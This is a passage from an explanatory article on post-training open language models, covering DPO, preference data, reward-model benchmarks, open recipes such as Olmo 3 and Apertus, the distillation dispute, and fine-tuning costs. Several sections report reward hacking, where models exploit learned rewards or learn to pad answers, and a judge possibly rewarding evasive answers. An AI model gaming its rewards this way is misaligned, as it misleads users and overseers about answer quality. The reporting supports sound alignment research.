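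At the start of training, the model's probabilities have not yet changed, so the formula gives the preferred answer a 50 per cent chance in every comparison. To reach 73 per cent with β at 0.1, training must multiply the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one by about 22,000. For a preferred answer of 200 tokens, raising the probability of each token by about 5 per cent is enough.

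Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights. It did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. DPO is simpler to run, but it relies on a fixed set of comparisons, ideally between answers from the starting model.

### Rewards from a program

Mathematics and coding tasks with checkable answers don't need anyone's preference. The reward comes from a rule instead of a model of human judgement.

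DeepSeek used this method for its R1 reasoning model, which it released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that each training step used 32 questions and 16 answers to each. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers earn the same reward. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained only with rule-based rewards, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that a model comes to exploit them during long training.

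The finished R1 also had to write well and refuse harmful requests, which a program cannot easily check. DeepSeek added preference rewards for both, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that more steps with these rewards could cause reward hacking. During this stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test in which a language model judges the answers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its mathematics score rose by less than 2 points. The ArenaHard gain may overstate the improvement, since DeepSeek had collected the preference judgements with ArenaHard's prompt format.

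Outsiders can rebuild checkable rewards more easily than preferences, because anyone can verify whether an answer is correct. Rebuilding them still takes work, partly because the original tests for many competitive programming problems are not public. DeepSeek therefore had a model write new tests for 7,655 problems, then kept the tests that correct programs passed and that exposed errors in faulty ones.

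### What developers hold

By the end of this stage, a developer may have a large collection of prompts, answers and judgements, the instructions it gave to annotators, written grading criteria (rubrics), and one or more reward models. A company with a popular chatbot also has feedback from its users. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) studies how to learn from actions such as copying, liking or sharing an answer. These actions are plentiful but ambiguous, since users may share an answer to mock it or take no action when they are satisfied.

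The instructions given to annotators can change which answer they prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI describes telling annotators to put helpfulness first when they judged training answers, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Someone who had the annotators' comparisons but not their instructions wouldn't know which rule they had followed.

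Meta published how much human feedback it collected for Llama 2. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model and rated how much better their choice was. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, nearly twelve times as many as in Anthropic's public helpfulness dataset. The conversations were also longer, averaging 3.9 turns. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because it was hard to train a single model to judge both. It released the language model's weights but not the comparisons or the reward models.

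DeepSeek's disclosures have become less detailed since R1:

| | Llama 2 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the judgements | Human annotators | DeepSeek-V3, for helpfulness | The model being trained, using rubrics |
| Amount of data | 1.4 million comparisons | 66,000 comparisons and 106,000 safety prompts with labelled answers | "Minimal" human annotation, no count |
| Source of the prompts | Annotators | Public datasets and consenting users, for helpfulness | Not stated |
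| Judging instructions | Outlined | Prompt for the judge published | Rubrics not published |
| Penalty strength β | 0.01 or 0.005 | 0.001 | Not stated |
| Comparisons released | No | No | No |

DeepSeek explained its method for R1 in enough detail for others to imitate. It used V3 to compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and averaged the results. It also published the learning rate and batch size for the reward models.

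For V4, DeepSeek switched to having the model grade its own answers during training. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, reinforcement learning improved the model's grading as well as its writing. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but its account of the method gives no figures to support this. A model that grades its own answers may also miss its own errors.

When a grader scores responses against rubrics, the rubrics contain many of the preferences that used to be spread across thousands of comparisons. An outsider who can't see the rubrics can't tell what the grader rewarded, and publishing them would be much easier than publishing Meta's 1.4 million comparisons.

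### What makes preference data good

Disagreement between annotators limits what a reward model can learn. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, annotators agreed with one another on 72 per cent of the training comparisons, where guessing would give 50. Even the researchers agreed with one another only about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons, but about 95 per cent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. In OpenAI's 2022 study, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time.

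These agreement rates limit how well a reward model can predict annotators' choices. If every comparison has a right answer and annotators make mistakes independently, two annotators who agree 73 per cent of the time are each right at most about 84 per cent of the time. Even a perfect reward model would therefore match no more than about 84 per cent of their choices.

Meta's reward models did much worse than that on average, mainly because so many of the pairs were close. The table shows how often each model agreed with the annotators on test data of its own kind:

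| Annotator's rating of the preferred answer | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Developers differ in how they handle close pairs, where one answer is only slightly preferred to the other. Anthropic left out the weakest preferences in 2022, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document this stage. For R1, DeepSeek also kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. Meta kept the close pairs but trained its reward models to score the two answers further apart when the annotator's preference was stronger. An outsider with only the final comparisons couldn't tell whether the developer had removed close pairs.

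High agreement among annotators also doesn't guarantee that they are judging the right thing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns against testing a model with the same annotators who trained it, because the model may have learned their quirks.

Length bias is one such quirk. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, the reward model learns to reward length, and the language model learns to pad. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *IR³* that, 42 per cent of the time, a model trained in the usual way wrote an answer that was both longer and worse than an alternative. They traced the extra reward to elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists, and penalising these features reduced the rate to as little as 15 per cent. DeepSeek tried to prevent length bias in R1 by making the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset.

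A bias towards short answers can also come from the training software. DeepSeek's cluster sometimes interrupts a model while it is writing. If the software restarted those answers, short ones would be more likely to be completed, and the model would learn to write shorter answers. For V4, DeepSeek saves every token so that an interrupted answer can continue where it stopped.

**Coverage** means including the situations in which the model will have to choose. Even a large dataset can have few examples of the distinction that matters. In Meta's safety data, only 18 per cent of comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47 per cent and unsafe in 35 per cent. Narrow data can also cause a model to lose skills. When Meta trained the third version of its model only on answers from the second, the model became worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best answers from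 all earlier versions solved this.

A reward model is less reliable on kinds of text it hasn't seen, so it helps to train it on comparisons of answers from the model being tuned. Llama 2's answers changed as it improved, so Meta collected new comparisons every week using the latest versions. On Meta's helpfulness test, its own reward model agreed with the annotators 63.2 per cent of the time, compared with 58.6 per cent for GPT-4 and 52.8 and 53.8 per cent for two public reward models. Training on Llama 2's answers probably explains only part of the gap, because Meta's reward model had also learned from annotators who followed the same guidelines as the test's annotators. Outsiders who reuse old comparisons for a new model should still expect them to be less informative.

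### Whether the weights reveal the preferences

DPO's formula may let an outsider recover a developer's preferences from the weights. The outsider calculates an answer's probability under the starting model and the trained model, takes the logarithm of the trained probability divided by the starting one, and multiplies it by the constant in DPO's formula. The result is called the answer's implied reward. In the earlier example, where the constant was 0.1, answer A went from a quarter as likely as B to five times as likely, a 20-fold increase. The gap between their implied rewards is therefore 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, the same as the original score gap.

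The calculation is exact only if the developer used a penalty of this form and training reached the best possible result. It also requires the model from immediately before preference training. Without β, the outsider can work out the order of the scores but not their size. The prompt-dependent term is unknown too, so the outsider can't use the scores to compare answers to different questions.

An implied reward can also be misleading when answers are reworded. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Implied rewards and separate reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the separate reward models were still right every time, but the implied rewards were right only about 2 per cent of the time. DPO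 had raised the probability of particular words, which lowered the probability of other words with the same meaning. The test was deliberately simple, with only eight answers. In more realistic tests, implied rewards usually did worse than separate reward models on paraphrases and translations, but as well or better on new subjects.

Implied rewards can also reflect memorised noise. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment that randomised the preference labels, so there was no real preference to learn. DPO still fitted the random choices almost perfectly, because it can adjust the probability of each token in an answer separately. A high implied reward may therefore mean only that the answer was in the training data.

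Beigi and colleagues tried to avoid some of these problems by fitting a new reward model to the two models' behaviour. They taught it to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also included four answers from the starting model. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) had earlier proposed a similar approach for models trained to avoid toxic language. In Beigi and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B with five known reward models, the reconstructed rewards agreed with the originals on 84 to 88 per cent of comparisons. A model trained on the reconstructed rewards was nearly as good as the original, winning 46 to 49 per cent of direct comparisons.

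These were favourable conditions, with a known starting model and a single reward. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same model, so a good reconstruction need not match the developer's reward. The method also recovers the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes, but it can't recover the annotators' individual judgements or show how much they disagreed.

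V4-Pro is a much harder case because comparing its base model with the finished one combines the effects of all the stages in between, which makes it easy to attribute a change to the wrong stage. Laubrock (2026) found in *Represented but misread* that post-training generally made models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change came from supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began.

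V4-Pro also combines several specialists, so at best the ratio would reflect a blend of their rewards. Even a single specialist might not fit the formula, because DeepSeek replaced the frozen starting model with the latest version every 400 steps during R1's training, and it kept V4's settings close to those of its earlier models. Olmo 3 would be a better test of the implied reward, because outsiders have checkpoints from each stage and can compare the result with the published preference data.

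## Replacing closed preference data

DeepSeek keeps its comparisons and rubrics private, so an outsider who wants to post-train V4-Pro's base model has to find other judgements of what makes a good answer. People can compare the answers, or another model can score them. A cheaper method takes one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model and assumes that the strong model's answer is better. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the result. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, published a set of human comparisons collected by Nvidia, and the Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 teams published examples of the other methods:

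| Method | Example | Size | Judge | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 comparisons | Three to five people each | Llama 3.3 70B: from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard |
| Scores from a model | Apertus 1.5 | 245,898 pairs | Alibaba's Qwen models | Larger model: from 55.3 to 61.2 on average, after a further round with new answers |
| Strong model against weak model | Olmo 3, reasoning version | 200,000 pairs | None | 7-billion-weight test model: from 70.3 to 72.9 on average |
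| Checkable tasks | Olmo 3, reasoning version | 104,869 problems | Programs, and a Qwen model for chat | Larger model: from 34.4 to 47.6 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions |

The gains come from different models and tests, so they don't show which method is best.

### Human comparisons

*HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier Nvidia paper, notes that most developers, including those of open models such as Llama 3, gave few details of their preference data. Anthropic and the volunteer project Open Assistant had published comparisons of model answers under permissive licences, but the models that wrote those answers are weak by current standards, and the projects had limited quality control. Nvidia paid for more careful annotation in its series, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added the annotators' written reasons.

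For the third dataset in the series, Nvidia's contractors recruited more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. People with relevant degrees judged answers to scientific questions, software engineers judged code, and fluent speakers judged answers to questions in 13 languages other than English. Annotators chose the better answer, rated how much better it was, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not consult a language model.

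For each comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that were closest together, and dropped the comparison if those three were still far apart. The remaining ratings agree very closely, partly because this filtering removed disagreement.

The published comparisons took between 121,000 and 202,000 ratings. If each rating took ten minutes and annotators earned $20 an hour, the labour would have cost about $400,000 to $670,000. At the same cost per comparison, the comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost 35 times as much.

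The dataset's CC-BY-4.0 licence allows commercial use as long as users give credit. To offer this licence, Nvidia used answers from 17 models whose terms permitted it, and signed an agreement with Mistral to cover two of them. Many of the prompts came from conversations with ChatGPT, so Nvidia replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with text from the permitted models.

### From GPT-4 to open-weight judges

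UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to rate answers, which avoided the poor quality of cheap human ratings. But Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 scored only 86 per cent on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better answer, while the best reward models later exceeded 95 per cent. GPT-4 also tends to rate its own answers, and those of models trained to write like it, more highly. OpenAI's terms of use can also limit what companies may do with the data.

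Newer open projects often use open-weight judges, which anyone can rerun. This avoids depending on a company's online service, though the judge's training is usually still private.

### Olmo 3's post-training, stage by stage

**Supervised fine-tuning.** The Olmo team fine-tuned its larger reasoning model on about 2.25 million examples. Most prompts came from public collections, including real conversations between people and chatbots. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote most of the mathematics and code solutions, and DeepSeek's R1 wrote the answers to chat and safety prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote tests for some of the code. The team then deleted incomplete or repetitive answers, answers that mentioned other developers, and reasoning that contained many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values.

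In preference training for the reasoning model, the preferred answer always came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many weights. The method is called delta learning because the difference between the answers matters more than the quality of either.

Ettinger and colleagues tested the idea on a 7-billion-weight version that averaged 70.3 on ten tests. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2. DPO on the pairs instead raised the average to 72.9. The team suspects the model had already learned from better examples, so imitating Qwen3 32B's answers made it worse, but it could still learn from the contrast between those answers and poor ones.

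For the direct-answer version, the team also tried having GPT-4.1 judge answers from several models. The table shows the average of nine tests after training the same 7-billion-weight model on different preference data:

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| The set made for Olmo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer models' answers, judged by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 |
| The same, always including answers from weak models | 56.3 |
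| The same, always rejecting the worst answer | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B, without a judge | 57.6 |
| The last two combined | 60.4 |

Using better models to write and judge the answers brought no improvement at first, probably because nearly all the answers were good and those in each pair differed too little. Unjudged pairs worked as well as the best judged pairs, but the two kinds helped with different skills, so the team used both.

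Scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while mathematics scores continued to improve beyond that. Both kinds of data also favoured long answers, because large models write more and GPT judges tend to rate longer answers higher. The team therefore limited the difference in length between the two answers in each chat pair to 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores at first, but reinforcement learning then went more smoothly and produced a better model.

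The last stage, reinforcement learning, used mathematics problems, programming problems and instructions that a program could check, such as a required format. For chat, Qwen3 32B scored each answer from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer.

These are the scores of the larger reasoning model after each stage:

| Test | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning (Olmo 3.1) |
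|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval, chat judged by a model | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Fine-tuning had already produced most of the reasoning ability. Preference training helped with chat, code and mathematics, but the longer reinforcement learning undid the whole gain in chat. Knowledge hardly changed at any stage.

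Preference training made a bigger difference to the direct-answer version, which doesn't write out its reasoning first. Its chat score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 and its mathematics score from 8.2 to 23.3. Reinforcement learning then raised the mathematics score to 57.9 but lowered the chat score to 59.8.

In a test on the smaller reasoning model, reinforcement learning worked better after preference training (average 74.1) than directly after fine-tuning (average 71.9). The test used only one run of each.

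### How Apertus 1.5 and K2-Horizon differ

The Apertus team took its prompts from Olmo 3's preference data but discarded the answers and labels. It had 24 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion weights, write new answers. Qwen3-235B scored each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and following instructions. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. This is close to delta learning, except that the team used scores to identify the strong and weak answers instead of assuming that the larger model did better.

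The team used these fixed pairs only for its 70-billion-weight model, whose answers became short and brittle without them. It then trained both that model and the 8-billion-weight one on pairs of each model's own fresh answers, judged by the smaller Qwen3.6-27B. The judge scored only helpfulness this time, because the four scores had mostly risen and fallen together.

Xu and colleagues report that preference training raised the smaller model's average score from 49.3 to 54.8. The larger model gained 25.9 points in chat and 12.5 in tool use. These gains are large, but the team measured them on the same tests it used during development.

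Using a model to judge answers is very cheap at this scale. For the 8-billion-weight model, the judge scored about 2.9 million answers in less than 12 hours on eight machines with four GPUs each. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to less than $800. The whole run, including training, would have cost less than $2,400.

The team also published the scored answers from the 24 models, so an outsider can run a different judge on them and build new pairs without generating the answers again.

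*K2-Horizon* describes training that relies more on checking results than on comparing answers. For the largest model, the team trained five specialist models, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when unsure. Each worked in a simulated setting, and a checker scored the outcome. The team then merged the specialists' weights, which took a few minutes and kept most of their gains. DeepSeek also trained specialists but merged them by distillation, which takes further training. K2-Horizon's post-training took 13.3 days in all, including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning, and ended with a long round of fine-tuning on demonstrations.

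Two smaller K2-Horizon models tended to repeat text endlessly. To correct this, the team built preference pairs from the models' own looping outputs. Such repetition is obvious enough that identifying it doesn't require an annotator or a general-purpose judge.

The K2-Horizon team lists its pretraining datasets for download, but outsiders have to regenerate the post-training data with the published code. To do so, they also need the models that the code calls, and their data will probably not be identical to the original.

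### Human and AI feedback compared

A fair comparison of human and AI feedback would keep the prompts, answers and starting model the same and change only the judge. Wang and colleagues came part of the way by training the same Llama 3.3 70B on several datasets, with the same method, to produce reward models. They tested these on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which both ask a reward model to tell correct answers from incorrect ones:

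| Training data | Judges | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, complete | People | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | People | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| INF-ORM-Preference | People and models | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Preference | People and models | 73.6 | 64.9 |

The human datasets did slightly better. This is weak evidence that people judge better than models, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, and Nvidia made both human ones. The extra human work also added little, since HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many comparisons as HelpSteer2 but scored only 1.2 and 0.3 points higher.

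Nvidia's headline results were 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench, from a reward model trained on the multilingual part of the new dataset, and 73.7 per cent on JudgeBench, from one trained on the English parts. Both beat the earlier records by about 10 points, but picking the best part for each test after seeing the scores makes the gain look larger than an outsider should expect.

### What reward-model benchmarks measure

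RewardBench, the older standard test, is no longer useful for comparing the best reward models because they all score so high. GPT-4 also helped choose some of the test's correct answers, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. For the chat part of RM-Bench, GPT-4o writes a good answer and then inserts an error, sometimes by changing a single word, and people check the result. In the hardest questions, the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the correct one.

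A high score on such a test doesn't guarantee a useful reward model. Wang and colleagues used three reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 62.4 on Arena Hard to begin with:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English parts | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Older Nvidia reward model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |

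The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the smallest improvement. Answer length may partly explain this. When both answers were short, the English and multilingual reward models each chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 60 per cent and the multilingual model's only to 78. Training with the English reward model therefore encourages longer answers more strongly, and the language model that judges Arena Hard may well score those answers higher.

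A reward model trained only on Nvidia's code comparisons did poorly on the code questions in both benchmarks. The benchmarks test only whether a program works, whereas Nvidia had told its annotators to consider comments and style as well. An outsider choosing an open reward model should therefore read the annotators' guidelines, which Nvidia published, as well as the benchmark scores.

Some reward models write a critique before giving a score. In Nvidia's tests in 2025, the best of these reached 85.5 per cent on RM-Bench by averaging 32 attempts. A single judgement of this kind takes more than 100 times as much computation as one from an ordinary reward model, so the method suits small evaluations better than training.

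### Public recipes with closed judges

An outsider can find out which model wrote or judged the data in Olmo 3's and Apertus's recipes, but not why that model preferred one answer to another. Alibaba has not published the training data for its Qwen models, and DeepSeek has not published R1's. If a judge model scores an evasive answer about Chinese politics slightly higher than a direct one, training will make evasion more likely, and the records will contain only the two scores.

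The Olmo team's filters can remove an answer that states a political position, but they can't detect when an answer omits a fact. They also can't filter the chat scores that Qwen3 32B gave during reinforcement learning, because those scores contain no text. Factual errors can reach the trained model in the same way if the judge also treats them as true.

Publishing the criteria helps only in part. The Apertus project has a public charter of principles for its models. In the last stage of training the 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B used the charter to suggest how each answer could follow it better, and the Apertus model was trained using those suggestions. The public principles were therefore interpreted by a model with unpublished training data.

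Xu and colleagues also had the Apertus model criticise its own answers. This version followed the charter better, winning 73.2 per cent of comparisons against 67.4 per cent with the Qwen judge. The team chose Qwen because the self-criticism version lost about 3 per cent in mathematics. They could therefore have removed the outside judge from this stage with a modest loss in mathematics, but the model would still have carried the influence of the Qwen judge from the stage before.

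Human comparisons have a smaller version of this problem, since nobody can fully reconstruct an annotator's reasons either. Nvidia's dataset at least includes written justifications and several ratings for each comparison.

### What a model learns from another's answers

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that distillation mostly copied style. They fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models improved little on knowledge and reasoning tasks that the copied answers did not cover.

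Reasoning models changed this picture. DeepSeek trained one of Alibaba's 32-billion-weight base models on R1's outputs, which include the written-out reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues tested it beside Alibaba's own finished version of that base model:

| Test | Alibaba's version | Trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 13.4 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 49.9 | 79.5 |
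| GPQA, advanced science | 44.6 | 61.8 |
| PopQA, recall of facts | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| AlpacaEval, chat judged by a model | 81.9 | 26.2 |

The model trained on R1's outputs was far better at mathematics and programming and far worse at chat, nearly the reverse of the 2023 result. A likely reason for the gains is that a worked solution shows a method the model can reuse, while a short answer gives only the result. Recall of facts did not improve, which fits the earlier finding.

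Copied reasoning can also cause faults. When Xu and colleagues added reasoning written by larger models to the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-weight model, its mathematics scores rose by 7 to 18 points. But its instruction-following scores fell by 12 to 14 points, mainly because about a quarter of its attempts at reasoning became repetitive and never finished.

### The dispute over Claude's outputs

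In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had distilled its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax's total would be nearly six times the number of examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

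The figure for DeepSeek is small, but some of those exchanges are directly relevant to preference data. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, as a reward model would. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to produce "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Its post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this evidence. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the allegation.

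The claims have since grown. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses. By September, Anthropic alleged five campaigns and nearly 200 million exchanges, including 151 million that Alibaba carried out to train Qwen models, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

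The US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA have made similar accusations against six Chinese developers. Caixin Global (2026) reports their claim that DeepSeek had used American models since late 2024 to generate training data for R1. If this is true, some of Olmo 3's fine-tuning answers come indirectly from a closed American model, through R1, and no one can tell which answers or which model from the Allen Institute's otherwise detailed records.

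Distillation is common, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that companies routinely use on their own models. Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins. Anthropic complains that the accused companies broke its terms of service and its ban on access from China. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

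In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, among others. The signatories asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised access to data, and argued for specific legal and commercial remedies instead of broad restrictions. Both sides have a commercial interest, since several signatories publish open models or sell hardware to people who run them, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models.

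*In Defense of Open Models* (2026), by an analyst at the market research firm IDC, makes a more detailed case, arguing that closed providers already decide who can use their models and can limit or suspend suspicious accounts themselves. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is difficult in practice, since one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

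IDC also argues that similar behaviour does not prove improper copying, because two developers may have used the same public research or data. This is a good reason not to presume that a capable open model was distilled, but it is a weaker reply to Anthropic's allegations, which rest on account records and not on how the Chinese models behave.

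## Fine-tuning a released model

Someone who has found suitable training data still has to get it into the model. There are four ways to change a downloaded model's behaviour, and most jobs need only the first or second. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro they compare as follows:

| Method | What it suits | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Write a better prompt | Format, tone and tasks the model can nearly do already | About 865 gigabytes, to run the model |
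| Train a small add-on | Narrow skills, a consistent style, reinforcement learning | About 1 terabyte |
| Train all the weights | Datasets too large for an add-on | At least 25.6 terabytes |
| Continue pretraining | A new language or specialist field | As for an add-on or full training, but for longer |

### When a prompt is enough

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it requires no training and is easy to undo. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured how much extra information a model needs to do a task well by looking for the shortest program that would bring it to a given score. The program's length included any prompt, training examples or add-on, but not the model itself.

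Researchers tested Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 on school mathematics, translation and following instructions. For some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes of extra information, about the size of one photograph, was enough for a strong score. Base models could reach the same scores but often needed megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. Someone who wants an ordinary assistant with a house style should therefore start from the post-trained model, try a prompt with a few worked examples, and train the model only if the examples don't help.

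### Training a small add-on

Most people who fine-tune large models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each matrix, or table, of weights:

new matrix = original matrix + constant × B × A

B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. Their product has the same shape as the original matrix, but together they contain far fewer numbers. A matrix of 7,168 by 7,168 has about 51.4 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 7,168 by 16 and A is 16 by 7,168, so training adjusts 229,376 numbers, or 0.45 per cent of the total. A higher rank allows more complicated changes. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

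Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025, compared LoRA with training all the weights of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It tested ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate for each case. The two methods did equally well on small and medium datasets for instruction-following and reasoning. LoRA did worse when the dataset held more information than its added weights could store, and in some cases when the batches were large.

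In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 add-on matched full training. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the training provides. When a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, the model learns about one bit per attempt. One experiment used 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 add-on for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts, or 5.3 million bits by the same count, so Thinking Machines predicts that a small add-on could reproduce that training too. Outsiders can check the basic result by following the instructions in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*.

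LoRA needs about two thirds of the computation of full training. The usual formula counts six operations per weight and token. Two of these calculate how to adjust the weight, and they are unnecessary for frozen weights. LoRA reduces memory use by much more.

Other comparisons have favoured full training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise unsafe prompts, 15 times with each method. Full training averaged 84.63 per cent and LoRA 82.57, and ten of the LoRA runs did worse than the worst full run. But these runs used learning rates fixed in advance. When other rates were tried later, LoRA's validation accuracy rose by 3.4 points at a quarter of the original rate, while full training gained only 0.2. Much or all of the gap may therefore come from the choice of learning rate.

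The same problem affects claims about improved versions of LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them against the original and found that all ended within 1 to 2 per cent of one another once each had a suitable learning rate. An outsider with a limited budget should therefore try several learning rates before trying several methods. In the Thinking Machines experiments, the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training. In the same experiments, an add-on for the attention matrices alone did worse than an equally large one for the rest of each layer.

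### The memory bill for full training

Full training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for the gradient used to adjust it, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for the optimiser's two running averages. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, so it would need 25.6 terabytes. That would fill 320 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving none for processing the text. Using few of the weights for each token doesn't save memory in training, just as it doesn't when running the model.

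An outsider needs the 320 processors mainly to hold the model in memory. They could train V4-Pro on a billion tokens in about an hour. That would take about 330 GPU-hours at 25 per cent utilisation, which costs $660 at $2 an hour.

An add-on avoids most of this. The frozen model takes about 865 gigabytes in the compressed form that DeepSeek distributes. If an add-on came to 0.45 per cent of all the weights, its 7.2 billion numbers would need about 115 gigabytes. Together they would just fit on a machine with eight of Nvidia's H200s, which have a combined 1,128 gigabytes, provided the training software can work with the compressed weights. Fireworks AI, a company that sells fine-tuning, similarly says that the engineering problem with LoRA is fitting the model on one machine, while with full training it is spreading a trillion weights over a cluster without leaving the processors idle.

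A team in Shenzhen has trained all of V4-Pro's weights on Huawei processors with only 64 gigabytes of memory each. According to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the team moved the optimiser's running averages and precise copies of the weights into the host computers' ordinary memory and brought them back in chunks. While a processor updated one chunk, the system loaded the next and wrote back the previous one. This reduces the processor memory needed per weight from 16 bytes to 4, or 6.4 terabytes in total, which would fill 100 of the processors.

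Speed was the other difficulty. With the public recipe the team started from, the processors ran at 11.67 per cent of their peak speed and spent more than half the time communicating with each other. The team raised this speed to 34.22 per cent of the peak by dividing the model differently and rewriting the slowest operations. Using the original recipe unchanged would have taken nearly three times as many processor-hours.

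### Workshop Labs and Kimi K2 Thinking

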